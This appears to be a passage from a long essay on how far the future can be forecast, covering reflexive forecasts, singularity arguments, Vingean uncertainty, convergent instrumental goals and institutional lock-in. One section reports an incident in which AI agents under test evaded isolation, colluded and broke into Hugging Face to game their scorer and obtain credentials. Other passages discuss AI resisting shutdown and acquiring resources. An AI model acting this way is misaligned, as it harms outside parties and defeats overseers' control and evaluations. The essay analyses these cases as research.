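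In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) modeled markets in which traders face uncertainty. Jordan showed that even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

Even when a correct forecast exists, there may be more than one. Suppose a regulator publishes the chance of a run on a bank. If the forecast is 30% or lower, depositors ignore it and the chance of a run is 10%. As the forecast rises from 30% to 70%, the chance rises linearly from 10% to 90%, and it stays at 90% for higher forecasts. Forecasts of 10%, 50% and 90% are therefore all correct if published. The regulator could know exactly how depositors respond and still be unable to work out how likely a run is, because that depends on which figure she decides to publish.

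Reflexivity can also reward dishonest forecasts. The Brier score gives a forecaster no reason to misstate her beliefs, but only if her forecast doesn't affect the event. Suppose the chance of a run is 0.2 + 0.6f. The only correct forecast is 50%, and its expected Brier score is 0.25. If the regulator publishes 100%, the chance of a run rises to 80%, and her expected score is

0.8 × (1 − 1)² + 0.2 × (1 − 0)² = 0.2.

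Lower scores are better, so the forecaster improves hers by publishing a false figure that frightens depositors. Publishing 0% gives the same score and makes a bank run much less likely, but she cannot use a scoring rule to choose between the two figures.

All of this assumes that the forecaster knows how people will respond, which researchers can sometimes measure. *How are Voters Influenced by Opinion Polls?* found in a survey experiment that voters were more likely to choose a party when they learned that it was gaining. It found weaker evidence that voters deserted a losing party, and no evidence that they gave it sympathy votes. A pollster could use such results to estimate g(f), although people may act differently on election day than they say they will in a survey.

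### Forecasts that become targets

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip company Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year for a decade. In 1975 he changed the rate to every two years. The industry turned this observed trend, known as Moore's law, into a plan. From the 1990s until 2016, chip companies and their suppliers published shared roadmaps that set out what each new generation of chips would require and when. A company that made lenses or chemicals could invest years ahead because it expected everyone else to be on schedule, and a company that fell behind risked losing its customers.

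The roadmaps also show how people can plan for knowledge they do not have. Red entries in their tables marked requirements that nobody yet knew how to meet. As Popper would expect, the engineers could not predict the solutions, but they could say which problems needed solving and by what year, and they often solved them.

It is hard to say how much the target itself contributed, because no comparable chip industry developed without Moore's law as a target. The target cannot have been enough alone. A roadmap calling for airliner speeds to double every two years would have failed quickly, whatever the airlines believed. Smaller components were physically possible for a long time, and customers paid for the improvement, so a shared expectation could help keep the pace steady. Moore's law is therefore a poor model for trends that no one is working to maintain. Sarma and colleagues list reflexivity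 as a limitation of forecasts of artificial general intelligence, which companies and governments also use in planning.

Computer scientists call the same effect in machine learning performative prediction. For example, a bank charges more interest to borrowers its model predicts will fail to repay, which makes repayment harder. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Juan Perdomo and colleagues call a model stable if it still best fits the data that people generate after reacting to it. Engineers often retrain a model on new data when its accuracy drops, much as the road agency corrected its forecast after each holiday. Perdomo and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, repeated retraining settles on a stable model if people's reactions are weak enough. A stable model need not be the most accurate one, just as the bank regulator's only correct forecast did not have the best score.

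Reactions to predictions may be small in practice. Perdomo and other colleagues later studied almost ten years of data from Wisconsin, where schools use a system that predicts which pupils are likely to drop out so that staff can help them. Very effective help would have made many of the warnings false. The system ranked pupils' risk accurately. It may have raised graduation rates by a few percentage points, but the researchers could not rule out zero effect.

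A school system makes new predictions every year and can learn from how they turn out, but someone who publishes a forecast for 2050 has no such series of results. Many of the people whose reactions will matter are still children, and they will have 24 years to read the forecast, forget it or try to prove it wrong before the outcome is known.

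## The claim that superhuman AI makes the future unforeseeable

Popper's argument concerns discoveries that people make. Some writers expect machines more intelligent than people to take over the work of discovery, and argue that nobody living before this transition could foresee what follows it. They call the transition the technological singularity. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a formula stops giving a usable value, as 1/x does when x is zero. Physicists use the word for the centre of a black hole, where their equations for gravity break down.

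### From von Neumann to Vinge

The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam applied the word "singularity" to history in 1958, in a tribute to his late colleague John von Neumann, a pioneer of the modern computer. Ulam recalled a conversation about how technology was changing human life ever faster. These changes seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not continue as people know them.

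In 1965 Irving Good, Turing's wartime colleague, described a way this could happen. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines, which could design better ones still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before 2000.

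In these passages, neither man claimed that the future beyond this point was unforeseeable, and Good even made a forecast specific enough to be proved wrong. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge added the claim of unforeseeability. In 1983, according to doc.surf's *technological singularity*, he compared the transition to "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) describes a point at which people must discard their old models. It also reports that science-fiction writers who extrapolated carefully had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future". Although Vinge was unwilling to describe what would follow the event, he did estimate its date, writing that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

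An entry on the forum LessWrong calls this view the event horizon thesis, after the boundary of a black hole, which nobody outside can see past. The comparison proves little, because no signal reaches forecasters from any future date, even a near one. They rely instead on models based on the past, so Vinge's claim depends on which of those models, if any, would stop working.

### Three claims under one name

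The economist Robin Hanson, in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, collected responses to Vinge in 1998. He invited 34 people to comment, 13 did so, and Vinge answered them. One of the 13 was the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who pointed out that writers used "the singularity" for at least three different things:

- Verticality: technology begins to advance extremely fast.
- Superintelligence: minds far more capable than human ones come into existence.
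- Unpredictability: people beforehand cannot know what the world will be like afterwards.

Vinge seemed to believe all three. Bostrom asked whether it would still count as a singularity if technology advanced very rapidly and superintelligence arrived, but people had foreseen the result quite well. He called this a purely verbal question, but one worth settling so that people would not talk past one another.

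Writers have not agreed on what "singularity" means. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, lists nine meanings and credits Bostrom with first noting the three main groups. Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, defines it without mentioning prediction, as a rapid rise to superintelligence in which each generation of systems creates a more intelligent one.

Unpredictability does not follow from the other two claims. Fast change can be foreseeable. Engineers can bring down a tower block in ten seconds and know where the rubble will lie. Superintelligence could also leave many forecasts as reliable as before. If its owners used it only to prove theorems, farmers could predict next year's harvest as well as they do now. And the future can be hard to predict without either fast change or superintelligence. Nobody in 2026 could name the winner of Brazil's 2050 election,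 even if all AI research stopped. Sandberg's review includes a model that produces a prediction horizon directly, but chaos in ordinary supply and demand causes that horizon.

An argument that rapid change makes the future unforeseeable must also assume that forecasters cannot learn the course of the change accurately enough. An argument from superintelligence must also assume that the outcomes in question depend on what the machines choose, and that people cannot foresee even the general character of those choices.

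### How a small error moves the date by decades

Vinge's argument that progress will accelerate starts with evolution. Animals adapt mostly by natural selection, which tests each design by letting it live or die. People can simulate outcomes in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. Machines that run these simulations even faster could speed up progress again, and might use that speed to build their successors.

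A simple equation can represent this feedback. Let x be the level of technology, or of economic output, and set it to 1 today. Suppose it grows according to

dx/dt = a x^(1+e),

where t is time in years and a is today's growth rate. Dividing both sides by x shows that the growth rate at any moment is a x^e. If e is zero, the rate never changes and growth is exponential. If e is above zero, the rate rises as x rises. With e = 1, for example, doubling x also doubles the growth rate. Solving the equation for e above zero gives

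x = (1 − a e t)^(−1/e),

which becomes infinite when a e t reaches 1, or after 1/(a e) years. The table uses a growth rate of 3% a year.

| e | x after 10 years | x after 30 years | Years until x is infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.35 | 2.5 | never |
| 0.4 | 1.38 | 3.1 | 83 |
| 0.5 | 1.38 | 3.3 | 67 |
| 0.6 | 1.39 | 3.6 | 56 |
| 1 | 1.43 | 10 | 33 |

After ten years, the values for e = 0.4 and e = 0.6 differ by about 1%, and an economist's estimate of world output could easily be wrong by that much. But the dates of the infinite point under the two exponents are 27 or 28 years apart. An economist who cannot rule out e = 0 cannot say that growth will reach an infinite point at all.

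Errors in today's value of x also matter more than they do under exponential growth, where a forecast that starts 1% too high is still 1% too high a century later. With e = 1, the same initial error grows to 11% after 30 years, and after 33 years the forecast is about a hundred times the true value.

The form of the equation can matter as much as the exponent. Sandberg describes several versions that the roboticist Hans Moravec tried. If x grows at the rate x(1 + ln x), it grows very fast but never becomes infinite, whereas at the rate x(1 + (ln x)²) it does. Starting from 1, the second version grows more slowly at first and overtakes the other only after x has grown about eightfold, so anyone who saw only the early growth would probably expect the wrong version to become infinite.

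A model by Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, is equally sensitive to spending. It counts time from when machines reach roughly human ability in computer science. Research then speeds up the growth of computing power, which adds to the research workforce. Sandberg reports that the model reaches infinity after about five years at one level of spending, after 11 years at a tenth of that level, and after more than 20 years at a hundredth.

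Someone who knew the right form and exact numbers for all these equations could predict their results completely, so the difficulty comes from not knowing them. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) make this point about exponential and runaway growth in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on progress beyond human-level AI. They write that uncertainty margins "rapidly explode", so the average or middle forecast may be of little use to a decision-maker.

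Their own figures show how quickly this happens. They estimate the yearly growth of effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more hardware, by multiplying three factors: 1.5 for better chips, 2.5 for more investment and 3 for better algorithms. The product is about 11, which they round down to 10, giving a factor of ten billion over ten years. But they also cite an estimate of 6 for algorithms, which would double the yearly factor and make the ten-year total 1,024 times as large.

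### Growth that meets a limit

Nothing real becomes infinite in a finite time. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population covering about 2,000 years, and IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026) recounts what happened to it. The curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. In its simplest form it is

N = C ÷ (T − t),

where N is the population, T is the date of infinity and C is a constant. This is runaway growth with e = 1.

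During the 1970s and 1980s, the curve came closer to the actual population than many demographers' projections did. The actual population began to fall behind the curve around 1993. By 2016 it was about 7.5 billion, while a curve of this form that passes through the 1960 population of 3 billion gives about 18 billion.

The cause of the failure was already present while the curve still fitted the data. Population had grown because medicine, hygiene and better food supplies kept more children alive, and as deaths fell, parents chose to have fewer children. Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026), a Hungarian news report, says the population explosion peaked in the early 1960s and then began to weaken. The United Nations now projects that population will peak at 10.3 billion in 2084. So for about thirty years, anyone who judged the equation only by its fit to total population had little reason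 to doubt it.

This counts against Vinge less than it may seem to. He told the commentators of 1998 that he had never meant anything would become infinite. Sandberg adds that an infinity in a growth model, like one in the equations for gravity, marks where the model stops applying. The model may still fit well before that point, and something important may happen near it. World population did change course within the period the curve covered, though people were not squeezed to death, as von Foerster and his colleagues had warned they would be.

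Genewein and colleagues expect limits to turn runaway growth into an S-shaped curve long before growth would become infinite, but they say nobody knows when this will happen to AI research done by AI. More capable systems may speed up research while each new result becomes harder to find, and the difference between these two effects is hard to measure early on. A forecast that includes these limits no longer predicts infinite growth, but it has a second unknown date, when growth slows.

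Hanson doubted that the feedback would be strong enough to cause runaway growth. People make the easiest improvements first, so further improvements get harder as the engineer gets better. Computers had made engineers far more productive for decades without making chips improve any faster, and average scores on intelligence tests had risen steadily over the twentieth century instead of accelerating. In terms of the equation, his examples suggest that e need not be above zero. But they all come from a time when people did the research, and a trained machine, unlike a trained engineer, can be copied. Sandberg considers extremely rapid growth likely if mental labour becomes copyable.

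Historical data do not settle the exponent either. Hanson found that three periods of steady exponential growth fitted estimates of world output over two million years better than a single runaway curve. Output doubled every 224,000 years among hunters, every 909 years among farmers and every 6.3 years in the industrial era. If each period lasts for a similar number of doublings, the next should begin some time in this century. This is a broad forecast of a jump in growth, unlike the runaway equation's specific date for infinite output.

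Speed therefore seriously limits forecasts of the timing and size of the change. Forecasters cannot say when a feedback loop in AI research would take off or level out, and they must allow for a wide range of dates. But speed gives no reason to think that every feature of the later world is unknowable. Hanson, for example, has used ordinary economics to model an economy in which machines replace human workers and output doubles within months.

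### Whether people would be like goldfish

Vinge also argued from the nature of superhuman minds, and this argument would apply even if change came slowly. He expected the new era to be as different from the human past as people are from lower animals. In discussion he compared people trying to understand their successors to goldfish trying to understand people.

Vinge did not think speed alone would produce such a gap. He called a human mind running a million times faster "weak superhumanity". Its ideas would still be human ideas, which other people could follow given enough time. "Strong superhumanity" would differ in kind. To illustrate the difference, Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years of dog life, would ever produce a human insight. His argument from incomprehension therefore applies only to strong superhumanity, which an intelligence explosion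 might not reach.

Hanson's main objection was that goldfish fail to understand people because they seem unable to think abstractly about anything, not because people are so much cleverer. People have general language, mathematics and sciences of the mind, and can use them to reason about minds very unlike their own. Groups can also understand and run systems that are too complex for any one member. As an example, Hanson mentioned how much researchers had learned about quantum computers after only a few years of serious work. He thought the future gets gradually harder to foresee the further ahead we look, as it always has, with no point beyond which we can foresee nothing.

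Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against this. He kept his intuition that superhumans would be unknowable, but said he increasingly found a more moderate picture plausible, in which the conscious part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a person's but draw on vastly better unconscious intuition.

Hanson was right that the comparison with goldfish fails, because it hides the difference between having a small capacity for abstract thought and having none. But his reply shows more about understanding than about forecasting. An engineer in 1900 could have understood how a transistor works if someone from 1950 had explained it, but that ability would not have helped him forecast the transistor. People might likewise be able to understand everything a superhuman machine does, slowly and with help, and still be unable to predict it. If the machine also works much faster than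 they do, it may complete its plans before they have understood the first one.

### Whether predicting a superintelligence requires being one

LessWrong gives a shorter argument for unpredictability. A person who could always predict what a superintelligence would do could do the same things herself, which would make her superintelligent. People are not superintelligent, so they cannot always predict what a superintelligence would do.

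The argument is persuasive for exact predictions of difficult work, for the same reason that nobody could have fully described the wheel before it existed without inventing it. A forecaster might get around the argument by running a copy of the machine's program, but then a superintelligence would be doing the predicting for her.

However, the argument shows only that she cannot always predict the machine's actions. At least some would surprise her, but she could still be right about most of them. The argument also doesn't apply to vague predictions. She may expect the machine to find a proof, and may even know that it will be long, without knowing a single line. Popper's claim about future results had the same limit. According to LessWrong itself, someone who knows a superintelligence's goals can predict that it will probably achieve them, even without knowing how.

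### "Not known" and "cannot be known"

Bostrom objected that Vinge's claim was far stronger than it sounded. Unpredictability in Bostrom's sense means that people cannot learn about a world with superintelligence, however hard they try. The claim that they know little about it is weaker and easy to accept. He noted that anyone who believed the stronger claim would have no reason to steer the transition, since they could not tell where their steering led. He doubted the claim even assuming both very fast change and superintelligence, and thought people could predict some features of that world with reasonable confidence.

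His distinction matters because the arguments above mostly support the milder statement. Nobody knows the right growth equation today, but better measurements might narrow the choice. Nobody knows what a superhuman machine would want either, but its builders may have some influence over that and may learn something about it before the machine is finished. To support the stronger statement, Vinge would have needed to show that no amount of such work could ever yield a useful probability, and neither the speed of change nor the comparison with animals shows this.

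Sandberg complained that many discussions end with the remark that nobody can predict anything after the singularity. In the version Hanson quoted, the remark ends inquiry as surely as the answer "It is the Will of God". Hanson reported that Vinge's admirers rebuked people for analysing the matter at all, and he asked Vinge to rebuke the admirers instead.

A belief can discourage research and still be true. If the later world were unknowable, giving up would save time. But people can find out which questions have answers only by trying to answer them, and if a belief stops them from trying, they won't find out whether it is wrong. Vinge did not act as if he believed the later world was unknowable. His 1993 paper describes several ways in which the new era might turn out badly, including human extinction and the use of roughly human minds as components in larger machines. He told the commentators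 that he enjoyed such speculation, and that if the transition were slow enough, speculating would be "a matter of life and death".

By the end of the exchange, Vinge was defending a more modest position. In *Singularity*, a message to the group, Vinge (1998) reduced it to two points: superhuman intelligence was a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress, and it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He said this left the form of the later world entirely open. In *Hardware Trends and Software Futures*, a talk to programmers, Vinge (2005) presented the singularity as only one of four scenarios and called what would follow it "intrinsically less knowable/predictable" than earlier advances.

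Later writers have combined the two ideas more openly. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* keeps inherent unpredictability in its definition of the Singularity but argues that people can still expect profound changes.

Hanson accepted most of the softer version and said the remaining dispute was about timing. Almost everyone agrees that the world of a billion years from now, if people's descendants survive, would be very hard to imagine today. Vinge expected changes on that scale within decades, most of them in the few years after superhuman AI arrived. Whether he was right is an empirical question about growth rates and how hard it is to improve an intelligent machine, so an argument about what people can know cannot settle it.

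The claim is defensible if it means that a transition to superhuman AI would make many forecasts that span it less reliable than forecasts over the same number of years without one. Past frequencies would come from a world without such machines, small errors in estimates of growth would become large ones, and some outcomes would depend on ideas that people could not have worked out for themselves. The prediction horizon would shorten for many questions, though by different amounts.

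The questions about 2050 show how much those amounts could differ. If superhuman machines arrived in 2040, the city's July temperature would still depend on sunlight and greenhouse gases, so a forecaster would mainly need to widen her range to allow for what the machines, or the people using them, did about emissions. To estimate the governing party's chance of winning Brazil's election, she would have only past elections held by and among people to go on, and she would first have to ask whether Brazil still chose its government that way.

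## What could still be predicted about agents smarter than us

A club chess player facing a grandmaster can predict few of the moves but can be almost certain of the result. Chess federations rate players from their past results. In the Elo system, which most of them use, a player rated d points above an opponent has an expected score of

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. A lead of 200 points gives 76%, a lead of 400 gives 91%, and a lead of 800 gives 99%. Suppose the weaker player could guess each of the grandmaster's moves with 50% accuracy. Her chance of guessing 40 moves in a row would be about one in a trillion, but she could still forecast her defeat with confidence.

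Vingean uncertainty means being unsure what a more capable agent will do but fairly sure that it will reach its goal. *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in the online AI safety reference Arbital, notes that as people grow more confident in a chess program's strength, they become surer that it will win and less sure of its next move. The programmers of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could not predict where it would move, but they knew it would try to win because they had written the rule it used to choose moves.

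Uncertainty about a smarter agent's moves differs from uncertainty about a die roll. Suppose a novice chess player assigns a probability to every move Deep Blue might make, including 1% for a move that seems to throw away its queen. A second machine picks its moves at random using the same probabilities. Her forecast of the next move is the same for both opponents, but she expects to lose to Deep Blue and has a fair chance against the random machine. She should be pleased if the random machine gives up its queen, but worried if Deep Blue does, because the move probably has a benefit she missed.

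In principle, anyone could predict Deep Blue's moves by working through its program on paper, as a reader of the Arbital entry objected. But Deep Blue could examine about 200 million positions a second, so a person checking one a second would need more than a thousand years to reproduce three minutes of its search.

### When the result is predictable

The novice can forecast the result only because she knows what her opponent wants. A grandmaster who wants to let a child win can lose just as reliably. The novice also knows the rules, that the game starts from a level position, and, from the rating gap, how much stronger her opponent is. Against someone of her own strength, she couldn't predict the moves or the winner.

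The 99% figure also rests on a huge record of past games. No comparable record exists for a superhuman AI system pursuing a goal in the wider world, so a forecaster has to judge its strength by argument. Greater intelligence also doesn't always help. Anyone who knows the basic strategy for noughts and crosses can draw against a perfect opponent.

Yudkowsky (2015) points out in *Cognitive uncontainability* that whether people can imagine all of an agent's possible strategies depends on the setting. A novice can't imagine everything a chess program might do on the board, but she knows it won't knock the board over. An AI system with more ways to affect the world might not stay within the game. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, a program playing noughts and crosses turns its own circuits into a radio, gets onto the internet and pays a bystander to punch its opponent.

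People may also fail to recognise a good strategy when they see it. Someone in the 11th century would have understood cooling a house with river water, but a sketch of an air conditioner would have meant nothing to them because they didn't know the physics behind it. Even with a full list of the machine's parts, they would have remained unaware of the option in the sense discussed earlier for unlisted outcomes.

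A forecaster can still set a minimum for how well a smarter agent will do. If a system is at least as good as people at everything relevant to its goal, it should do at least as well as the best plan people can think of. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* calls such a system efficient relative to humans. In a comment on that entry, a reader objected that such discussions switch between extremely powerful agents and systems that are better than people at some tasks and worse at others. The minimum holds only for the first kind, and every AI system observed so far is of the second.

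### What Yampolskiy's proof shows

In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, claims to prove that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict which actions a superintelligence will take, even if they know its final goals. He restates the LessWrong argument from the previous section as a proof by contradiction. If a person could make such predictions, they would be as smart as the superintelligence, which is by definition smarter than any person.

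The proof therefore rules out only a perfect record of predictions. It also doesn't identify any decision that nobody could foresee, because the definition compares the machine with individuals, not with everyone together. Every person must miss some decisions, but one person may foresee what another misses.

Yampolskiy grants that people can still predict better than chance. He also cites the physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld, who found that some processes can be predicted on a coarser scale even when there is no shortcut to their exact details. So his result is compatible with fairly good forecasts of what a superintelligence will achieve.

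Yampolskiy's conclusion that unpredictability will forever make completely safe AI impossible does not follow from the proof. Engineers can sometimes guarantee something about every action a program takes without predicting any particular action. For example, a chess program that chooses only from a list of legal moves will never make an illegal one, however well it plays. Yampolskiy also relies on Rice's theorem, which rules out any general method for deciding whether any given program will behave in a certain way. Like Church's theorem, it leaves open whether someone can prove this about a particular program. Perfect safety may still be out of reach for a different reason, since nobody can list everything that might go wrong in the world.

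### A known task and an unforeseen target

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

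The test's designers had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks, and these agents looked for a way to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway. According to Wijk and colleagues, they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They did not find a general way to fool it during the period studied.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks", so a forecaster who knew those tasks and expected the agents to solve them in the intended way would have been wrong. A forecaster who expected them to seek a passing score by any means they could find would have been right about what they tried to do. But she would have had no particular reason to name Hugging Face, and she would have been wrong to expect the agents to succeed.

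The conditions that make a chess result predictable were missing. The agents pursued a different goal from the one OpenAI had assigned, and nobody had listed all the routes open to them. There is also no reason to think they were more intelligent overall than the people testing them. Yudkowsky notes that a less capable system can still surprise people if it searches among options they tend to overlook.

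The agents' goal was hard to identify even afterwards. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* gives the earlier explanation, that they wanted to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues thought learning about the scorer was the more important goal, but they had to rely heavily on other AI agents to read the records and warn that those agents made mistakes.

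People also failed to foresee the attack partly for practical reasons. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and staff decided they did not need to stop the evaluation. OpenAI accepts in its technical report that some early signals could have led to a quicker response. According to The Decoder, METR had already documented dozens of incidents of agents misbehaving at major AI companies. From that record, a forecaster could have given a high probability to some agents trying to cheat on a test, but only a very low one to an attack on Hugging Face that week. One case cannot show whether either probability was well calibrated, especially a case that people study because it went badly.

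### Means that serve almost any end

A forecaster who doesn't know an agent's goal may still be able to guess what it will need. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems with almost any goal would tend to protect themselves, acquire resources, improve their own abilities and resist changes to their goals. For example, a machine usually can't prove theorems or make paperclips once someone has switched it off, so either goal gives it a reason to avoid being switched off. Bostrom later developed the idea, and writers on AI now use the term "convergent instrumental goals" for aims that agents with different final goals would all pursue as means to those goals.

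Suppose an agent can switch itself off or stay on, and staying on gives it access to nine other final outcomes. If each of the ten outcomes is equally likely to be the one it wants most, there is a 90% chance that it will stay on. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved more generally that, in certain decision problems, keeping options open is best for most possible goals.

The 90% figure assumes every goal is equally likely, but engineers don't pick goals at random. If they succeed in training a system to prefer being off when someone asks it to stop, the number of other outcomes doesn't matter. Resources are also more useful for some tasks than for others. An agent asked to translate one page by noon has little use for a power station, and acquiring resources takes time and may provoke opposition.

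Yampolskiy makes the much stronger claim that all sufficiently intelligent agents will converge on these goals, which is a surprisingly confident forecast for a paper about unpredictability. Highly intelligent people don't always want resources. The mathematician Grigori Perelman, for example, turned down a million-dollar prize in 2010. The claim could be limited to single-minded planners, which might exclude Perelman, but nobody knows whether advanced AI systems will be single-minded planners.

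In the Hugging Face incident, agents seem to have sought resources as a means to other goals. Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the report *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* lists obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials among their reasons for joining the attack. But this is only weak evidence about agents doing other work, because these agents had been working on hacking tasks, where stolen credentials are an ordinary tool.

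Even if the argument is right, it supports only general forecasts. Someone who knows that every company needs revenue can't predict from that alone what a given company will sell.

### Competition and physical limits

In his 1998 comment on Vinge, which Yampolskiy quotes, Bostrom suggested that if several independent agents compete, economic reasoning should predict some of their behaviour. Suppose two groups of machines start with equal resources, and one reinvests enough to grow by 10% a year while the other grows by 5%. After a century, the faster-growing group has about 99% of the total. A forecaster could predict that agents that reinvest heavily will own most of the resources, without knowing their plans or which group will reinvest more.

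The prediction fails without real competition, and Bostrom himself suspected there might not be several competitors. One system might become dominant, the rivals might agree to limit growth, or governments might tax or regulate the faster group. Economic rationality also concerns how agents pursue their ends, so we cannot use it to predict what a winner will do with its resources once it no longer has to compete.

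Physical laws apply whether there is one agent or many. In a 1998 commentary, the physicist Michael Nielsen proposed using them to rule out some futures. Since the nearest star beyond the Sun is 4.2 light-years away, nothing that leaves Earth in 2050 should arrive there before 2054, however clever its designer. People can also discover new limits without new experiments. In 1982, physicists used theory from the 1920s to prove that no device can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state.

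A law that rules out one way of doing something may not rule out the result. No chemist can turn lead into gold with ordinary reagents, but physicists at CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, have done it for a tiny fraction of a second by sending lead nuclei past each other at nearly the speed of light. A forecaster who had called the result impossible would have been wrong. Someone in the tenth century would have been even less successful at setting limits on the technology of the twentieth. Today's physics is far better tested, but it still permits an enormous range of possibilities. Bostrom expected a superintelligence to spread through space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. Physics sets the maximum speed, but the prediction also depends on the superintelligence wanting to spread.

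### The values present at the start

Bostrom also proposed a way to predict the distant future in more detail. People will create the first superintelligence, so they may be able to influence its values. With very advanced technology, it could then reshape the world to fit those values. A forecaster would therefore need to consider only the values that influential people are likely to hold when they build it. Each set of values would lead to its own final state. Bostrom called this the track hypothesis because history, once on a track toward one of these states, would continue to its end.

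If Bostrom is right, forecasting the next million years becomes largely a matter of forecasting a few decades of politics and engineering. That would be much simpler, although even the winner of a single election can be hard to predict 24 years ahead. Bostrom also conceded that knowing the dominant value might reveal little about the resulting world. Even if someone knew that a superintelligence would maximise pleasure, it could be hard to work out what arrangement of matter would do that.

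The hypothesis depends on builders giving a system the values they intend. In 1998 Bostrom thought they would fail only if they made a serious mistake. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he treated giving a system the intended values as one of the central difficulties. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were far from superintelligent, but they show that the goal a system is assigned can be a poor guide to the goal it pursues. Several powerful systems with different values may also compromise or conflict in ways that lead to a world none of them wanted. And a system need not try to maximise anything, in which case history may have no final state.

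### Institutions that might last for millions of years

The track hypothesis also holds only if the winning values last. Human institutions rarely keep their original aims for long, because founders die, successors have their own ideas, and officials misread or disobey their instructions. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued that human-level AI could remove these causes of change. An institution run by AI systems could store a precise record of its goals, consult preserved copies of its original systems about what those goals meant, and replace any system that departed from them. If it also had no serious rival, they thought it could pursue the same goals for millions, and plausibly trillions, of years.

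Digital storage makes part of this credible. Suppose an institution keeps three copies of a record, compares them regularly and corrects each digit by majority vote. If each copy of a digit has a one-in-a-million chance of being corrupted between checks, and the faults are independent, the majority is wrong about three times in a trillion. With five copies, it is wrong about once in 10¹⁷.

Even small differences in stability compound over long periods. An institution with a 50% chance of surviving each century has about a 0.1% chance of lasting a thousand years. At 99.9% per century, the chance is about 99%. If advanced AI makes institutions that stable, the far future could be easier to forecast after its arrival than before, which is nearly the opposite of Vinge's original claim.

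Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives more reasons to expect stability in *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*. New inventions would no longer disrupt a civilisation that had already invented every major technology. Better forecasting would help those in power avoid mistakes, though chaos would still limit what they could forecast. And if star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, no one could take them by force.

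These reasons are much more speculative than the arithmetic of copying. Nobody has attacked a star system, so there is no evidence about whether attackers or defenders would have the advantage. Popper's argument about discoveries would matter little in a world with nothing important left to invent, but the people or machines in that world might not know they had reached this point. A technology they had not discovered could be the one the institution had failed to guard against.

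A goal's meaning can also change while its wording stays the same. If an AI system's values are spread through everything it has learned, as people's seem to be, new experience may change them. The institution could forbid the system from any reasoning that might change its values, but this could also prevent it from solving new problems. Restoring an old copy of the system keeps the old interpretation but loses whatever the system has learned since. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argued mainly that such an institution would be possible, which leaves open how likely anyone is to build one.

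If they are right, who controls advanced AI early on could matter for as long as the institution lasts. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* disputes the idea that extinction is the only event with predictable effects on the very distant future. It also argues that extinction may determine less of that future than people assume. If humans died out and most other mammals survived, the paper puts the chance that another species would develop higher intelligence while the Earth remained habitable at above 50%.

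Lock-in would help forecasters far more after an institution takes control than before. Suppose that in 2026 ten possible institutions seem equally likely to end up in control, and whichever one does will last for a million years. A forecaster in 2026 has a 10% chance of naming the one in power in the year 3000. She has the same chance for the year 500,000, so her accuracy would be poor but would not decline for later years.

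## How accuracy has fallen with distance in real forecasts

Measuring how fast accuracy falls with distance requires forecasts that include a probability, have come due and can be compared with a baseline. Very few forecasts made ten or more years ahead meet all three conditions. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, searched for them for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that wanted to know how far it could rely on its own long-range forecasts. His main finding was that very little can be learned from past forecasting exercises.

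### Why old forecasts are hard to learn from

Many old forecasts are too vague to judge as right or wrong. One 1964 forecast was that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but it included no standard for how often they had to be right to count as reliable.

Others are precise but still hard to judge without a baseline. A 1980 forecast put world population at 6.35 billion in 2000, up from 4.1 billion in 1975, and the actual figure was about 6.1 billion. Continued growth at the early-1970s rate of about 2% a year would have given 6.7 billion, so the forecast was more accurate than this simple baseline. But most old forecasts concern things nobody had been counting, such as the arrival of a new kind of machine, and Muehlhauser could rarely find a baseline for those.

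Old forecasts also tend to lack probabilities, so nobody can check their calibration. The forecasters had little reason to try hard, since in most of the exercises nobody seems to have planned to check the answers.

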